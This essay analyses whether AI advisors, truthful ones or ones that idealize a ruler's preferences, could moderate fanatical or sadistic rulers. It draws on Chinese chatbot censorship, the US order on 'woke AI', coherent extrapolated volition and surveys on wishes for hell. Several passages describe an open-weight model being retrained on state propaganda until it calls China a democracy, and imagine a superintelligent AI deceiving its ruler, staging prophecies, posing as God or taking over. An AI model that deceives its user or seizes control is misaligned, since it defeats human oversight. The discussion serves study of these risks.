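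China's leaders already know that the army killed protesters in 1989. They keep the subject out of chatbots because they fear what citizens would do with the information. This motive fits the finding that Chinese models respond especially cautiously to requests to organize. A fanatical ruler could demand the same filters for a different reason, because he thinks the forbidden answers are enemy lies. The engineers' work would be the same in both cases, so China's success at controlling its chatbots suggests that such a ruler could control his country's chatbots too.

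### Accurate reports for leaders

Communist governments have long dealt with the dictator's dilemma by running two information systems. In *Eyes Only*, Dimitrov explains that China has both public media and internal (*neibu*) media that only cleared insiders may read. The best-known internal bulletin is *Neibu cankao* ("Internal Reference"), which reporters at the state news agency, Xinhua, began compiling in 1949. In The China Project's *Martin Dimitrov on 'Dictatorship and Information'* (2023), he names state security and the party itself as two other channels through which leaders learn about popular discontent.

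Dimitrov argues in *Dictatorship and Information* (2023) that a regime can solve the dilemma. Using documents from communist Bulgaria and from China, he concludes that dictatorships with plenty of information last longer, though not forever. His count of reports on hunger and famine in the internal bulletin *Neibu cankao* covers the years of the Great Leap Forward, so such bulletins could carry news that a public newspaper could not have printed.

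But the people who write secret reports can also be afraid. In *Tombstone*, his history of the famine, Yang Jisheng quotes a Xinhua reporter who saw corpses in roadside ditches near Xinyang in 1959. The reporter did not dare to write an internal report, because he had seen what happened to people who told the truth.

An AI could do some of this work without fear, and Chinese law allows one. Under Article 2, the 2023 measures apply only to services offered to the public, so an institution can develop and use a model internally without making it uphold socialist core values. There is no public evidence that China's leaders consult such a model. If they wanted one, their engineers could start from existing models, leave off the filters and undo as much of the political training as possible.

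### Less fanatical, or only more effective?

Most of what a ruler learns from internal reports helps him stay in power. If he knows which city is angry about food prices, he can send grain before people riot, or send police. The grain helps the city, but he can do either without doubting his doctrine. An editor of *Neibu cankao* could report hunger among peasants but could not dispute Marx.

A private AI has an advantage over a bulletin here because the ruler could also ask it about Marx. He could hear the answer without an audience and then announce a new policy as his own idea.

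In 1978, after Mao's death, Chinese Vice Premier Gu Mu toured five Western European countries with a group of officials and reported to the party's leaders how far China had fallen behind. The findings strengthened the case for the market reforms that began that year. But several of those leaders had suffered in Mao's campaigns and already had reasons to doubt his economic doctrine. The example suggests that accurate information can help rulers abandon a doctrine once their faith in it is weak, though it is much less clear whether it would have changed Mao's mind.

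Keeping the truth private also creates problems. The ruler may stop believing that a minority is dangerous while his soldiers still hear from the public chatbot that it is. If he then tries to end the persecution, he has to explain why the chatbot was wrong. Sharing the private AI with his officials would help him govern, but it could also help them overthrow him. In Bulgaria, the plotters who removed the communist leader Todor Zhivkov in 1989 apparently dared to act only after reading security reports about growing discontent.

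The arrangement may also fail when the ruler dies. His successor will probably have grown up with the public chatbot. By the time he gets access to the accurate one, he may have believed the doctrine for forty years, as Stalin had believed that organisms inherit acquired traits.

### Propaganda in foreign models

A ruler who consults a foreign AI to avoid his own propaganda may still encounter some of it. *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on research in *Nature* that found Chinese state media in a large public collection of training text. Several American models could reproduce distinctive phrases from the state media.

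The researchers then asked American models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. The Chinese answer was more favorable to China's leaders and institutions 69 percent of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88 percent for Claude Opus, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if language made no difference. A wider comparison of 37 countries found a similar tendency where the press is less free. A ruler who consults a foreign AI in his own language may therefore hear a milder version of what his newspapers print. There is no evidence that Beijing planted this material to influence American companies' models.

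American models can also apply a repressive country's restrictions to users elsewhere. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, had researchers in Australia ask ten models, nine of them American, for criticism of various leaders. On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 percent of requests about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests, so a developer can avoid the problem.

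### An American order that requires truth

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order on the AI that federal agencies buy. It sets two conditions for language models, and the budget office repeats them in a memo, the White House's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). First, a model must be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information", give priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Second, it must be a neutral, nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers to favor an ideology.

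The truth-seeking condition is close to the definition of a truthful AI advisor, and supporters can point to a real failure it would address. In February 2024, Google's Gemini drew German soldiers of 1943 as Black and Asian people because Google had tuned it to show a range of people without making exceptions for history. Google apologized and stopped it from drawing people for several months. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) says the budget office's memo reads like ordinary rules for high-risk contracts and uses "woke" only when citing the order's title.

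Critics think the order is itself ideological. The order calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) one of the most destructive ideologies in AI, and David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, said DEI was its main target. A TechYes article accuses the administration of using federal money to make companies repeat Trump's talking points, probably even in the chatbots that ordinary people use. CDO Magazine reports that researchers and industry experts doubt whether anyone can build a truly neutral model.

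The critics are right that whoever enforces such a rule decides what counts as neutral. An official could use the neutrality condition to reject a model for giving an accurate answer about race or climate. But the order is far weaker than China's rules. It covers only what agencies buy, it allows exceptions for national security systems, and a company that dislikes its terms can still sell to other customers.

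The memo gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their internal rules and told them to revise existing contracts, according to GovExec (2025). In the Convovo test, seven months after that deadline, GPT still overwhelmingly chose Democrats when researchers forced it to pick a candidate, while Grok chose Republicans. So the order had not made commercial chatbots agree with the administration by late 2026. The test gives little evidence about whether the models that agencies bought had become more truthful.

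### Who would judge whether an AI is truthful?

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed general standards for what AI systems assert. Courts often have to establish what a human liar believed, which would be difficult with an AI. The proposal therefore focuses on "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI should have been able to tell were probably false. The claim that Jews poisoned the wells would count as one whether or not the AI believed it. Developers would train their models to meet the standards, and institutions would test them before release and judge complaints afterwards.

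Evans and colleagues acknowledge that political interests could capture these institutions and use them for censorship and propaganda. In an online discussion, a reader asked whether politicians and executives who liked the idea might put more pressure on AIs to believe false things, or to lie about what they believe.

Evans and a co-author replied that some regulation is likely anyway once AI systems repeatedly deceive people. They expected politicians to look for advice at that point, and thought it would be better if the people advising them had already considered the dangers. They also argued that it is usually right to fix a problem and then deal with any new problem the solution creates.

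This is a reasonable answer for a country where courts and newspapers can challenge a bad decision, but it offers little protection against a ruler who appoints the people who judge what is true. China's standard already calls for companies to make answers conform to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", and the same government controls much of what counts as mainstream. In 1949, an official in Stalin's Soviet Union testing an AI for negligent falsehoods would have failed it for saying that genes exist.

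### Could anyone bind a ruler to an honest foreign AI?

A ruler could not write his doctrine into an AI if it came from a foreign company that refused to change it. The leading American developers have published principles that would rule out many of the changes he might want. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic wrote to guide its models, says that Claude should basically never lie, even to spare someone's feelings. OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells the company's models not to mislead or flatter users.

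Both companies also restrict what their models may help with. In its document, Anthropic notes that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who could refuse. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands" and to refuse to help with such seizures of power, even if the request comes from Anthropic. OpenAI rules out using its models for persecution or mass surveillance.

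These restrictions make a fanatical ruler less likely to keep the AI as an advisor. If he asked whether a minority was plotting against him, it would tell him there was no plot. If he then asked for a list of the minority's leaders to arrest, it would refuse. Developers have good reason to accept this loss of influence. An AI that helped with the list might keep his trust long enough to change his mind about the plot, but people would be in prison by then.

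Published principles also bind a company only as far as it chooses. Anthropic's document covers its general-access models and mentions that the company trains some specialized models that do not fully fit it. A government with enough money could ask for such a model. The company might refuse, but the government could then ask a competitor.

Governments sometimes accept outside checks on their facts when they get something in return. In 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina for inaccurate inflation and growth figures, and Argentina introduced a new price index the following year. Lenders might insist that a ruler let an honest foreign AI audit his budget, but they would have much less reason to care what it told him about heretics.

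A ruler can also block a foreign AI he doesn't want. Article 20 of China's measures provides for technical action against foreign services that break the rules, and the major American models are mostly unavailable in China. The ruler can then download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights so that anyone can run and retrain it. His spies could also steal the weights of a better model.

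Retraining a model may not take long. In a study Osmonbekov describes, researchers gave Meta's open-weight Llama 2 further training on just 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state. Nearly 80 percent of the time, its answers were then more favorable to Beijing than the original model's. The original model called China an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 examples it called China a democracy. Llama 2 was a small model from 2023, and a stronger one might be harder to retrain or suffer more side effects, but a government can produce far more than 64,000 examples.

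The ruler's decision then depends on how much worse the obedient model is. Suppose the honest foreign AI would raise his country's output by 10 percent and a retrained open-weight model would raise it by 9 percent. By rejecting the honest AI, he would lose about 1 percent of output, which is less than many rulers have given up for their doctrines. If the obedient model added only 2 percent, he would have a strong reason to keep the honest AI, at least for engineers and planners. He could still forbid them to ask it about the doctrine.

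## An imagined theocrat with a superintelligent advisor

A ruler who retrains an AI until it agrees with him risks making it worse at everything else. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and co-authors imagine a ruler without this problem, the leader of a theocracy (a state governed in God's name) in 2040. He gains access to a superintelligent AI, one that far surpasses people at almost everything. He has overseen the torture and execution of thousands and sponsored terrorist organizations around the world. He has also let guards rape female political prisoners before executing them, to make sure the women would be damned. The AI is aligned with his preferences, meaning it tries to do what he wants. How should it act?

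The rapes depend on the factual claim that a woman who dies a virgin might go to paradise. A former Iranian official has described the same practice and the same rationale. A truthful AI could tell the leader that there is no evidence for the claim about paradise. If he believed the AI, he would lose that reason for the rapes, though he might still want to punish the women in other ways.

Althaus and co-authors doubt that an AI acting in the leader's interests would tell him the truth about his doctrine. He would have to accept that his cherished beliefs were false, that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities, and that his enemies had been largely right. Most people find it painful to admit much smaller mistakes. The AI might instead spare him that pain and change the world to match his beliefs. It could try to build the paradise and the hell his scriptures describe, and even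 present itself as God.

This argument shifts from what the leader wants to what would be comfortable for him, but people sometimes want the truth even when it hurts. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that their whole life had been a computer simulation, and that they could either stay in it or return to reality. Of those told nothing about their real life, 46 percent chose to stay, compared with 87 percent of those told they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison. The groups were small and the question was hypothetical, but the theocrat is more like the prisoner, because the truth about his life is terrible.

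It also matters whether the theocrat wants the world to match his doctrine or only wants to believe that it does. If belief is enough, the AI could give him a convincing illusion of victory and let the heretics go. If he wants heretics to actually be punished, the illusion would not give him what he wants, however happy it made him.

### What he would want if he knew more

People who discuss what an AI should be aligned with usually mean one of three things. The AI could do whatever its user wants now. It could follow fixed principles regardless of who uses it, but this helps only if sensible people choose the principles, since a fanatic could choose a holy book or *Mein Kampf*. Or it could do what its user would want after learning and reflecting more, which is called preference idealization. If a man asks for a glass that he thinks holds water but that actually holds poison, an AI that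 idealizes his preferences will not hand it to him.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of superintelligent AI, proposed the best-known version of this idea in 2004 and called it coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. The AI would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". "Coherent" refers mainly to combining many people's predicted wishes. The AI would act where those wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. Strictly speaking, a single ruler therefore has only an extrapolated volition, but people who argue about rulers usually call it a CEV. Althaus and co-authors regard the proposal as largely outdated and use it to illustrate the general idea.

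Unlike a truthful advisor, an AI that idealizes a ruler's preferences doesn't have to tell him anything. It could predict what a better-informed version of him would want and act on that prediction, whether or not the real ruler asks about the doctrine or believes the answer. But if he ordered an execution and the AI refused because a wiser version of him would have opposed it, he would probably conclude that the AI was broken or that an enemy had tampered with it. The arrangement could survive only if he had agreed to it beforehand or could not switch the AI off.

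### Yudkowsky's terrorists

In the paper that introduced CEV, Yudkowsky considers what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers were the first to build a superintelligent AI that did what they intended. He argues that this would not necessarily be a disaster for everyone else, because the technical problem is so hard that anyone who solved it would have to be careful, scared of mistakes and used to checking their own reasoning. His imagined programmers still have al-Qaeda's morals, and they fear ruining the future of Islam by accident. So they ask what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew who was about to build such an AI. They would tell him to aim it at something deeper in himself, rather than write his own opinions into it, and to include all the world. Then they realize they should take the same advice.

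This argument relies on a selection effect. Suppose that 10 percent of fanatical groups have this kind of humility, and that a humble group has a 20 percent chance of solving the problem while a dogmatic group has a 1 percent chance. About 69 percent of the groups that succeed would then be humble.

Althaus and co-authors reply that a fanatical group could steal the technology or adapt what others have built. If humble and dogmatic groups are equally good at stealing, only 10 percent of the groups that obtain the AI will be humble, so the selection effect disappears. The theocrat of 2040 has only obtained access to an AI, so Yudkowsky's argument gives no reason to expect him to be humble.

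A ruler could also hire people who have the humility he lacks. Tetraspace, in *Alignment to Evil* (2026), first notes that authoritarians fire people who bring them bad news, which is a reason to think they will fail at alignment. The likely result would then be an uncontrolled AI that kills everyone, including the ruler. But Stalin, who drove out his geneticists, still found physicists who could build him an atomic bomb. Tetraspace worries most about researchers who want humanity to survive. They may work loyally for the ruler because they fear he would otherwise hire somebody incompetent, and their caution would give him control of the world.

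### Why more knowledge might not change him

The pessimistic argument about preference idealization has four steps:

1. The theocrat's deepest wish is for vindication of what he already believes.
2. He rejects the idea that learning more should change his beliefs, because nobody can improve on the word of God.
3. The person he wishes he were is more devout and more unwavering than he is now.
4. An AI that helps him become that person will therefore make him more fanatical.

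Althaus writes in *David Althaus's Shortform* that fanatical ideologies would probably resist change even if humanity spent a long time reflecting before doing anything irreversible, as some have proposed.

Many people who are not fanatics also say that evidence should not overrule their faith. In the World Values Survey, about 30 percent of Americans said they would side with their religious beliefs in a conflict with science. More than half of Iranians and more than 90 percent of Pakistanis agreed that religion is always right in such a conflict. But it is easy to agree with a general statement, so these answers are weak evidence of how someone would react to a particular discovery they could check for themselves.

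A bigger problem for the pessimistic argument is that idealization is based on what the theocrat would want if he knew more, whether or not he thinks he needs to know more. If his religion is false, a version of him that knows everything knows this too, and might see no point in the faith. The real theocrat, however, might wish to be a man whose faith no discovery could shake. In that case, the two parts of Yudkowsky's formula, knowing more and being more the person one wished to be, conflict, and the result depends on which one the AI prioritizes.

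### Making a prophecy come true

On November 4, 1995, a law student named Yigal Amir shot Israel's prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, who had agreed to transfer parts of the West Bank to Palestinian control. Althaus and co-authors use Amir as an example of a believer who tries to change reality when it conflicts with his beliefs, and write that he apparently wanted to make predictions in the Torah come true. They also quote the sociologist Charles Selengut, who gives a somewhat different motive, Amir's belief that God had promised the land to the Jews and that Rabin had no right to give it away. Amir himself appealed to a rule of Jewish law that permits killing a person who is about to cause the death of others.

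An advisor could have responded to some of these motives better than others. The appeal to Jewish law depended partly on a prediction that Rabin's policy would get Jews killed, and Amir could have discussed the evidence for that with someone he trusted. The claim that God promised the land is much harder to test. A wish to fulfill prophecy may be harder still to argue with. Selengut describes believers who consider it their duty to carry out what God has willed, so they can act to fulfill a prophecy without doubting that it is true.

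The jihadist group ISIS is a clearer example. It wasted resources holding Dabiq, a Syrian town of little strategic value, because a prophecy named it as the site of a final battle against the armies of "Rome". Syrian rebels backed by Turkey captured the town in October 2016 after a short fight, and ISIS said that this was not the battle in the prophecy.

A theocrat with a superintelligent AI could have it stage the prophesied battle, so he would not need an excuse like this. His followers would see the prophecy come true and might become more certain of the doctrine. But if the AI would have staged the battle whether or not the doctrine was true, the battle is not evidence for the doctrine. A truthful advisor could explain this to the theocrat, but it would have to be willing to say that events it had staged itself did not support his beliefs.

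### The case for Putin

In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argues that people greatly overestimate how badly a cruel ruler would behave if he had everything he wanted and could make himself wiser. Habryka thinks Putin has done terrible things and lacks important parts of a good moral compass, but he blames much of what dictators do on their situation. A dictator who depends on a small group of supporters has to buy them off, crush his rivals and fake elections, whatever he would prefer. If an AI made his position completely safe, he would no longer need to do these things.

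Habryka also points out that Putin has friends, people he loves, and a sense of beauty that he shares with most of humanity. He guesses that the great majority of people, including bad ones, would eventually want a world full of happy and interesting lives. His argument relies on how much humans already have in common, and doesn't assume that every intelligent being would discover the same moral truth. He claims that Putin's idealized values would be far better than extinction or a future shaped by inhuman values, but doesn't claim they would be as good as his own.

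Habryka makes an exception for people fanatically dedicated to a belief system, which may include the theocrat, but he guesses that such people can't hold on to power because the competition is too demanding for a damaged mind. This seems too optimistic, given how long Hitler held power. Habryka might reply that even Hitler's movement contained few real fanatics. In the comments under his post, he calls the description of fanatics in the essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* a caricature. He writes that nobody defends an ideology "at all costs", and that a huge share of believers give it up or mellow when the people around them change. He especially objects to classifying hundreds of millions of people as fanatics. A commenter answers that the essay describes the extreme end of a scale, and that a few extreme people can do great harm if they control a state.

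Habryka is probably right about most followers, but his reason, that they mellow when they meet widespread opposition, is less reassuring about a theocrat who has spent decades killing or imprisoning his opponents. The AI might be the first member of his circle in years to tell him he was wrong.

Other commenters on Habryka's post doubt that a ruler would reflect at all. Zach Stein-Perlman thinks a ruler with a superintelligent AI would probably not change his mind about anything crucial, and might not listen to an AI that contradicted his convictions or implied he was a bad person. Habryka answers that Putin understands the value of intelligence and would have centuries to improve himself, so he would have to work hard to stay the same. But a ruler can become much better at getting what he wants without asking whether he should want it. The theocrat, for example, might use his new intelligence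 to study theology and military strategy.

The habits that keep a dictator in power may become part of his character. One commenter argues that Stalin's paranoia was how he prevented coups, so it can't be separated from his competence. Such a man would not necessarily relax if an AI removed every threat. The theocrat may have begun persecuting heretics partly to secure his position, but after forty years he may believe that a good ruler persecutes them.

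### Do values converge once false beliefs are gone?

A commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026), a reply to Habryka, argues that most religious and political disputes "dissolve under truth and reflection". A man who hates Jews because he thinks they caused a depression has no reason to hate them once he understands economics. The commenter guesses that fewer than 5 percent of people would still want large-scale suffering after reflection. The post itself estimates that 5 to 50 percent of people value suffering for its own sake, but neither figure is based on data.

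The theocrat's case for persecution depends heavily on factual claims, such as that God exists, that God revealed one particular book, and that heretics lead other people to eternal punishment. If the last claim were true, silencing heretics might even look merciful. If he stopped believing all three, he would lose most of his stated reasons for cruelty. This is the strongest reason to hope that he would change, and it applies less to a ruler who never claimed to be helping anyone.

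But Thane Ruthenis, commenting on Habryka's post, suggests that a zealot may have come to see hell as part of a just world, in which case he would still want it after learning that there is no God. (A ruler may also simply enjoy cruelty, which is a different problem.) Another commenter notes that a man with a superintelligence that carries out his every wish has more or less become a god. If he has always believed that a god may send people to hell, becoming one gives him no reason to change his mind.

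The experiment on antisemitic beliefs fits both views to some extent, because hostile people became less hostile but still disliked Jews. They had lost only part of one belief, so the result is weak evidence about someone who learned everything.

Losing a false belief could also make a person dangerous. A commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* worries that undeniable proof against their religion might drive believers to despair, and that one of them would then be in charge of everyone's future. The post's author describes rulers whose plans don't depend on any factual error, such as one who thinks death gives life meaning and so makes everyone mortal.

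If a ruler's values are this uncertain, it might be safer for the AI to follow its own. In *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, argues that current AI systems are more patient, honest and selfless than most people. Evolution often rewarded human selfishness and cruelty, while developers can try to avoid rewarding them in training. A person who seizes control of the world is also likely to be unusually immoral. But he adds that an AI could take over only if its developers had failed to align it, which would be a bad sign about its other values.

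Habryka reaches the opposite conclusion, and would rather extrapolate Putin's values than those of a current model such as Claude. The two are partly comparing different things, since Davidson is mainly concerned with the values a person or an AI has when it takes over, and Habryka with the values that would emerge after very long reflection. Davidson's comparison matters more for the theocrat if he never reflects. One commenter on Habryka's post adds that anyone who can reliably align an AI with a ruler could probably also align it with virtue, and should do that instead.

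### Who chooses how he reflects?

In the essay *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith questions whether idealizing a person's values gives a single answer. Habryka and his critics talk about "Putin's CEV" as if it did. Carlsmith discusses the view that people should value whatever an idealized version of themselves would value. He argues that there are many ways to idealize someone, that they may lead to different values, and that there need not be any fact about the person that settles which is correct. Asking the idealized self to choose doesn't help, because somebody first has to decide which idealized self to ask.

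*Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* gives an example in which Hitler gains perfect knowledge and complete control over his own mind, and the order in which he gains them changes the result. If the knowledge comes first, he realizes that Jews did not cause the things he blamed on them. "No more anti-semitism," he thinks, "but I better erase everyone's memory first." If the self-control comes first, he notices that his values might drift and makes his Nazi ideals permanent, so nothing he learns later can change them.

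One commenter replies that locking in one's values is a strange thing to do, and that a superintelligent advisor would warn against it. Another answers that religious people might do it to make sure they never lose their faith. The theocrat has an even better reason if he believes that apostates go to hell. To him, a small risk of losing his faith is a small risk of infinite pain, so permanently locking in his values looks like a sensible precaution.

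Someone else objects that learning a fact already changes a person, so the two steps can't be separated. On this view, a Hitler who locks in his beliefs before learning the truth has not completed the process, and his fixed ideals are not his extrapolated volition. This is a reasonable way to define the term, but it guarantees that the process corrects him by excluding any process that doesn't. A real theocrat could still choose an excluded process.

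Yudkowsky anticipated part of this problem in his paper. He uses "spread" for when a person's extrapolated wishes could turn out in several ways, and "muddle" for wishes that contradict each other, as when someone would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. A commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* explains that the AI is supposed to consider all the paths and act on what they have in common. If half of Hitler's paths led to tolerance and half to permanent Nazism, they would have little in common on the question that matters most. The paper doesn't settle how to weigh such paths.

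Two commenters discuss a possible safeguard in which a person tries out a change to his mind for a limited time, and the AI then restores his earlier self. The earlier self reads a record of what the changed one thought and decides whether to make the change permanent. This would protect an ordinary person from an irreversible mistake. But it would also keep the theocrat from giving up his false beliefs, because his earlier self would read the thoughts of an unbeliever and refuse to become one.

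So either side of the dispute could be right about the theocrat, depending on the procedure. A procedure that gives him complete knowledge before he can alter himself would probably weaken his doctrine. If he has theologians design the procedure, or lets his present self veto every change, the doctrine would probably become permanent. As one of Habryka's critics remarks, anyone with a better procedure in mind still has to persuade the dictator to accept it.

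### An invitation to confirm the faith

Althaus and co-authors suggest that an advisor could try to persuade him by presenting the inquiry as a chance to confirm his certainty, telling him, "If you're truly right, more knowledge can only vindicate you". They think some fanatics might accept, but warn that fanatics are skilled at fitting contrary evidence into what they already believe.

Taken literally, the sentence is false, because evidence sometimes misleads. Suppose the doctrine is true and each of eleven independent inquiries has a 20 percent chance of misleading him. A majority of the eleven will mislead him only about 1 percent of the time. The invitation is therefore nearly accurate if he agrees to a large amount of evidence, but much less accurate if he agrees to a single test.

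If the theocrat is 99 percent sure of his doctrine, he should expect a fair inquiry to support it almost every time. The AI expects nearly the opposite. If it invites him to inquire and lets him think it shares his expectation, it deceives him, even if it says nothing false about his religion. Anthropic's constitution for Claude forbids creating false impressions with technically true statements, so an advisor that followed this rule would have to say more. It could tell him that it expects the inquiry to go against him, acknowledge that he expects the reverse, and suggest that they agree in advance on a fair way to find out.

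This version still appeals to his confidence, and he may find it more of a challenge. If he reacted to the warning as the survey participants in *Just the Facts* did, the AI probably wouldn't lose much influence.

The theocrat could respectably decline to test his beliefs, however. Deuteronomy forbids putting God to the test, and a ruler of almost any faith could say that a believer who needs proof has already begun to doubt. He could also agree to the test and protect his beliefs by explaining away each result. To prevent this, the AI would have to get him to say beforehand which findings would count against his beliefs, such as a date for a manuscript or the failure of a particular prophecy. If he refuses to name any, he may be less sure than he says, or his faith may include no claims about what anyone will observe.

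Thomas Stuart Ferguson, a Mormon lawyer in California, set himself this kind of test unprompted. In 1952 he founded an organization, later funded in part by his church, to look for archaeological evidence of the peoples described in the Book of Mormon. Its archaeologists did respected work in southern Mexico but found nothing that confirmed the book. In 1967 the church acquired fragments of papyri that had belonged to its founder, Joseph Smith, who had said his collection contained writings of Abraham. Egyptologists identified the fragments as ordinary funerary texts. In letters from the 1970s Ferguson called the Book of Mormon fictional, though some of his relatives deny he lost his faith.

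If the letters show what he really thought, the inquiry changed the mind of a sincere believer who had expected it to prove him right. But the change took about twenty years, and he kept attending church and told only a few people. A theocrat who reached the same conclusion would have a stronger motive for silence, because if he spoke up he would have to explain why he had executed thousands of people for saying the same thing.

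## A ruler who wants others to suffer

The theocrat could give reasons for his cruelty, and an AI could test some of them. Another ruler might have no doctrine and believe nothing false about his victims. He knows that his prisoners are innocent and that torturing them achieves nothing, but he has them tortured out of sadism, the enjoyment of other people's suffering for its own sake. A truthful advisor could only confirm what he already knows about his prisoners.

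Some people enjoy causing harm. In a 2013 experiment, the psychologist Erin Buckels and colleagues had volunteers choose among unpleasant tasks, such as cleaning toilets or dropping live bugs into a grinder. People who scored high on a sadism questionnaire were more likely to choose the grinder. A hidden barrier kept the bugs safe. In a second experiment, only the sadists were willing to do extra, boring work for the chance to blast an innocent stranger with noise.

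### Why no fact refutes the wish

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the Scottish philosopher David Hume explained why nobody can refute a desire like this. A belief represents the world, so it is false if the world is different, but a desire doesn't represent anything. Hume compared being angry to being thirsty or more than five feet tall, none of which is a claim that could be true or false.

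Facts can therefore count against a desire only by showing that a belief accompanying it is false. Hume thought this could happen in two ways. Someone may fear or hate a thing that does not exist, as Hitler hated a Jewish conspiracy, or he may choose means that don't work, as Stalin did when he wanted more wheat and backed Lysenko. In both cases, Hume thought, the desire ends as soon as the person sees his mistake, just as he stops longing for a fruit once he learns that it tastes bad. If a desire involves neither mistake, Hume held, reason cannot condemn it, even if it is a man's preference for the destruction of the whole world over a scratch on his finger.

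The sadist makes neither mistake. His prisoners exist, and torture does produce the pain he wants.

Real cases are often harder to classify. Uday Hussein, whose father Saddam ruled Iraq, had footballers beaten when they lost, according to players who later escaped. An advisor could have told him that players with injured feet lose more matches. That would have given him a reason to stop if he wanted to win, but not if he wanted the beatings themselves and was using the defeats as an excuse.

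Some philosophers reject Hume's view. Derek Parfit argued that a desire can be irrational in itself, and imagined a man who doesn't care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. This man would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. If Parfit is right, an advisor could truthfully tell the sadistic ruler that he has a strong reason to stop. But the ruler could agree and still not want to. Hume also claimed that only another desire can hold a desire back, and this matters more for the prisoners than whether the ruler is irrational.

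### Costs, risks and substitutes

The sadist also wants other things, and an advisor can show him how cruelty affects his chances of getting them. Suppose he wants to stay in power, and that torturing prisoners raises his risk of being overthrown from 2 percent a year to 5 percent. His chance of still ruling after ten years then falls from 82 percent to 60 percent. He might decide that the pleasure isn't worth the risk. But he might instead torture people in secret, where the risk is lower, and the advisor would only have made him more careful.

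A truthful advisor could also suggest a substitute, since an advanced AI could create realistic victims who feel nothing. Buckels's volunteers got their enjoyment without hurting any bugs, but they thought the bugs were dying, and the advisor would have to tell the ruler that his victims were not real. Some sadists might accept this, since many people enjoy violent films while knowing that nobody gets hurt, but a ruler who wants the pain to be real would refuse.

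A sadist may be easier to deal with than a fanatic, for two reasons. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that many people with cruel or callous personalities seem to know it and wish they were different. An advisor could tell such a ruler what might help him change. Most such people are also fairly selfish and opportunistic, so others could more easily pay them to stop being cruel. A fanatic is more likely to be proud of his wish to punish and to take an offer of payment as an insult.

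### Would he hate them if he knew them?

The contrast between the two rulers also looks less sharp when hatred comes from ignorance. In an online discussion of how an all-powerful ruler might change over the centuries, one writer conjectured that knowing more about a person increases our capacity to love them more than our capacity to hate them. Strangers are easy to hate, and some discoveries about a person increase the hatred, but the writer doubted that anyone could keep hating a person they went on learning about. If this is right, a ruler's hatred may depend on what he doesn't know, even if he believes no false doctrine.

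The writer made an exception for someone who learns about a person in order to work against everything that person values. A sadist probably falls under this exception. For example, if he learns that a prisoner loves her brother, he can make her suffer by threatening him.

The conjecture is also hard to reconcile with people who murder a spouse after decades of marriage. Another participant in the discussion objected that a ruler can choose his company. A racist who spends his life with racist friends may come to understand them very well and learn nothing about anyone else. An advisor could describe the ruler's victims to him in detail, but the ruler would have to want to listen.

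### People who would build a hell

Fanatics can also want suffering for its own sake. Althaus and co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries about extreme, eternal punishment, and analyzed the answers of the 1,084 who passed their quality checks. They counted the people who agreed with a statement in favor of such punishment, answered "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves this.

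| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| If there is no hell, we should create one for evil people | 11–14 percent | 19–25 percent |
| The world should have a system that torments deserving people forever | 8–11 percent | 19–24 percent |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11 percent | 16–23 percent |

The first statement tests for a terminal preference because it is about what people would want if hell did not exist. If an advisor convinced those who agreed with it that hell doesn't exist, they would have a reason to build it. Religion can't be the whole explanation, since most people in China are not religious in this sense and China had one of the higher rates of agreement.

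The data have serious problems. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, admitted to dishonest answers, or gave percentages that could not both be true. In Pakistan only 13 percent of the sample remained, and even these people often contradicted themselves. About half agreed that we should create a hell, but only a quarter also chose "forever", and about a tenth met all three conditions. Participants came from online survey sites and did not represent their countries. Some may have rushed to earn more per hour, or agreed just to express their dislike of evil people.

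Random clicking would produce some of these answers but probably not all of them. Someone who answered at random would qualify about 4 percent of the time, because three of the seven points on the agreement scale counted as agreement, "forever" was one of eleven options, and nearly any position on the percentage slider was enough. A harder problem is that some people may want hell to exist because they think it would deter crime. An advisor could change their minds with evidence about deterrence. A survey could identify them by asking whether they would want hell to exist even if nobody knew about it, since a secret hell couldn't deter crime.

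Wanting to create hell correlated with sadism at 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It correlated at 0.26 to 0.37 with several signs of fanaticism, such as believing that some texts or people are always right. These correlations are modest. Squaring them shows that sadism accounts for roughly 6 percent of the variation in people's answers, and any one sign of fanaticism for at most about 14 percent. So most of the support for hell does not come from people who enjoy cruelty. Some supporters may find torture unpleasant and still think that justice requires it.

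### What a believer in just deserts could learn

Retributivism is the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and that their suffering is good in itself. A retributivist ruler has to believe that a particular person did something, that he did it freely, and that people who do such things ought to suffer. Only the last of these beliefs is purely a value judgment.

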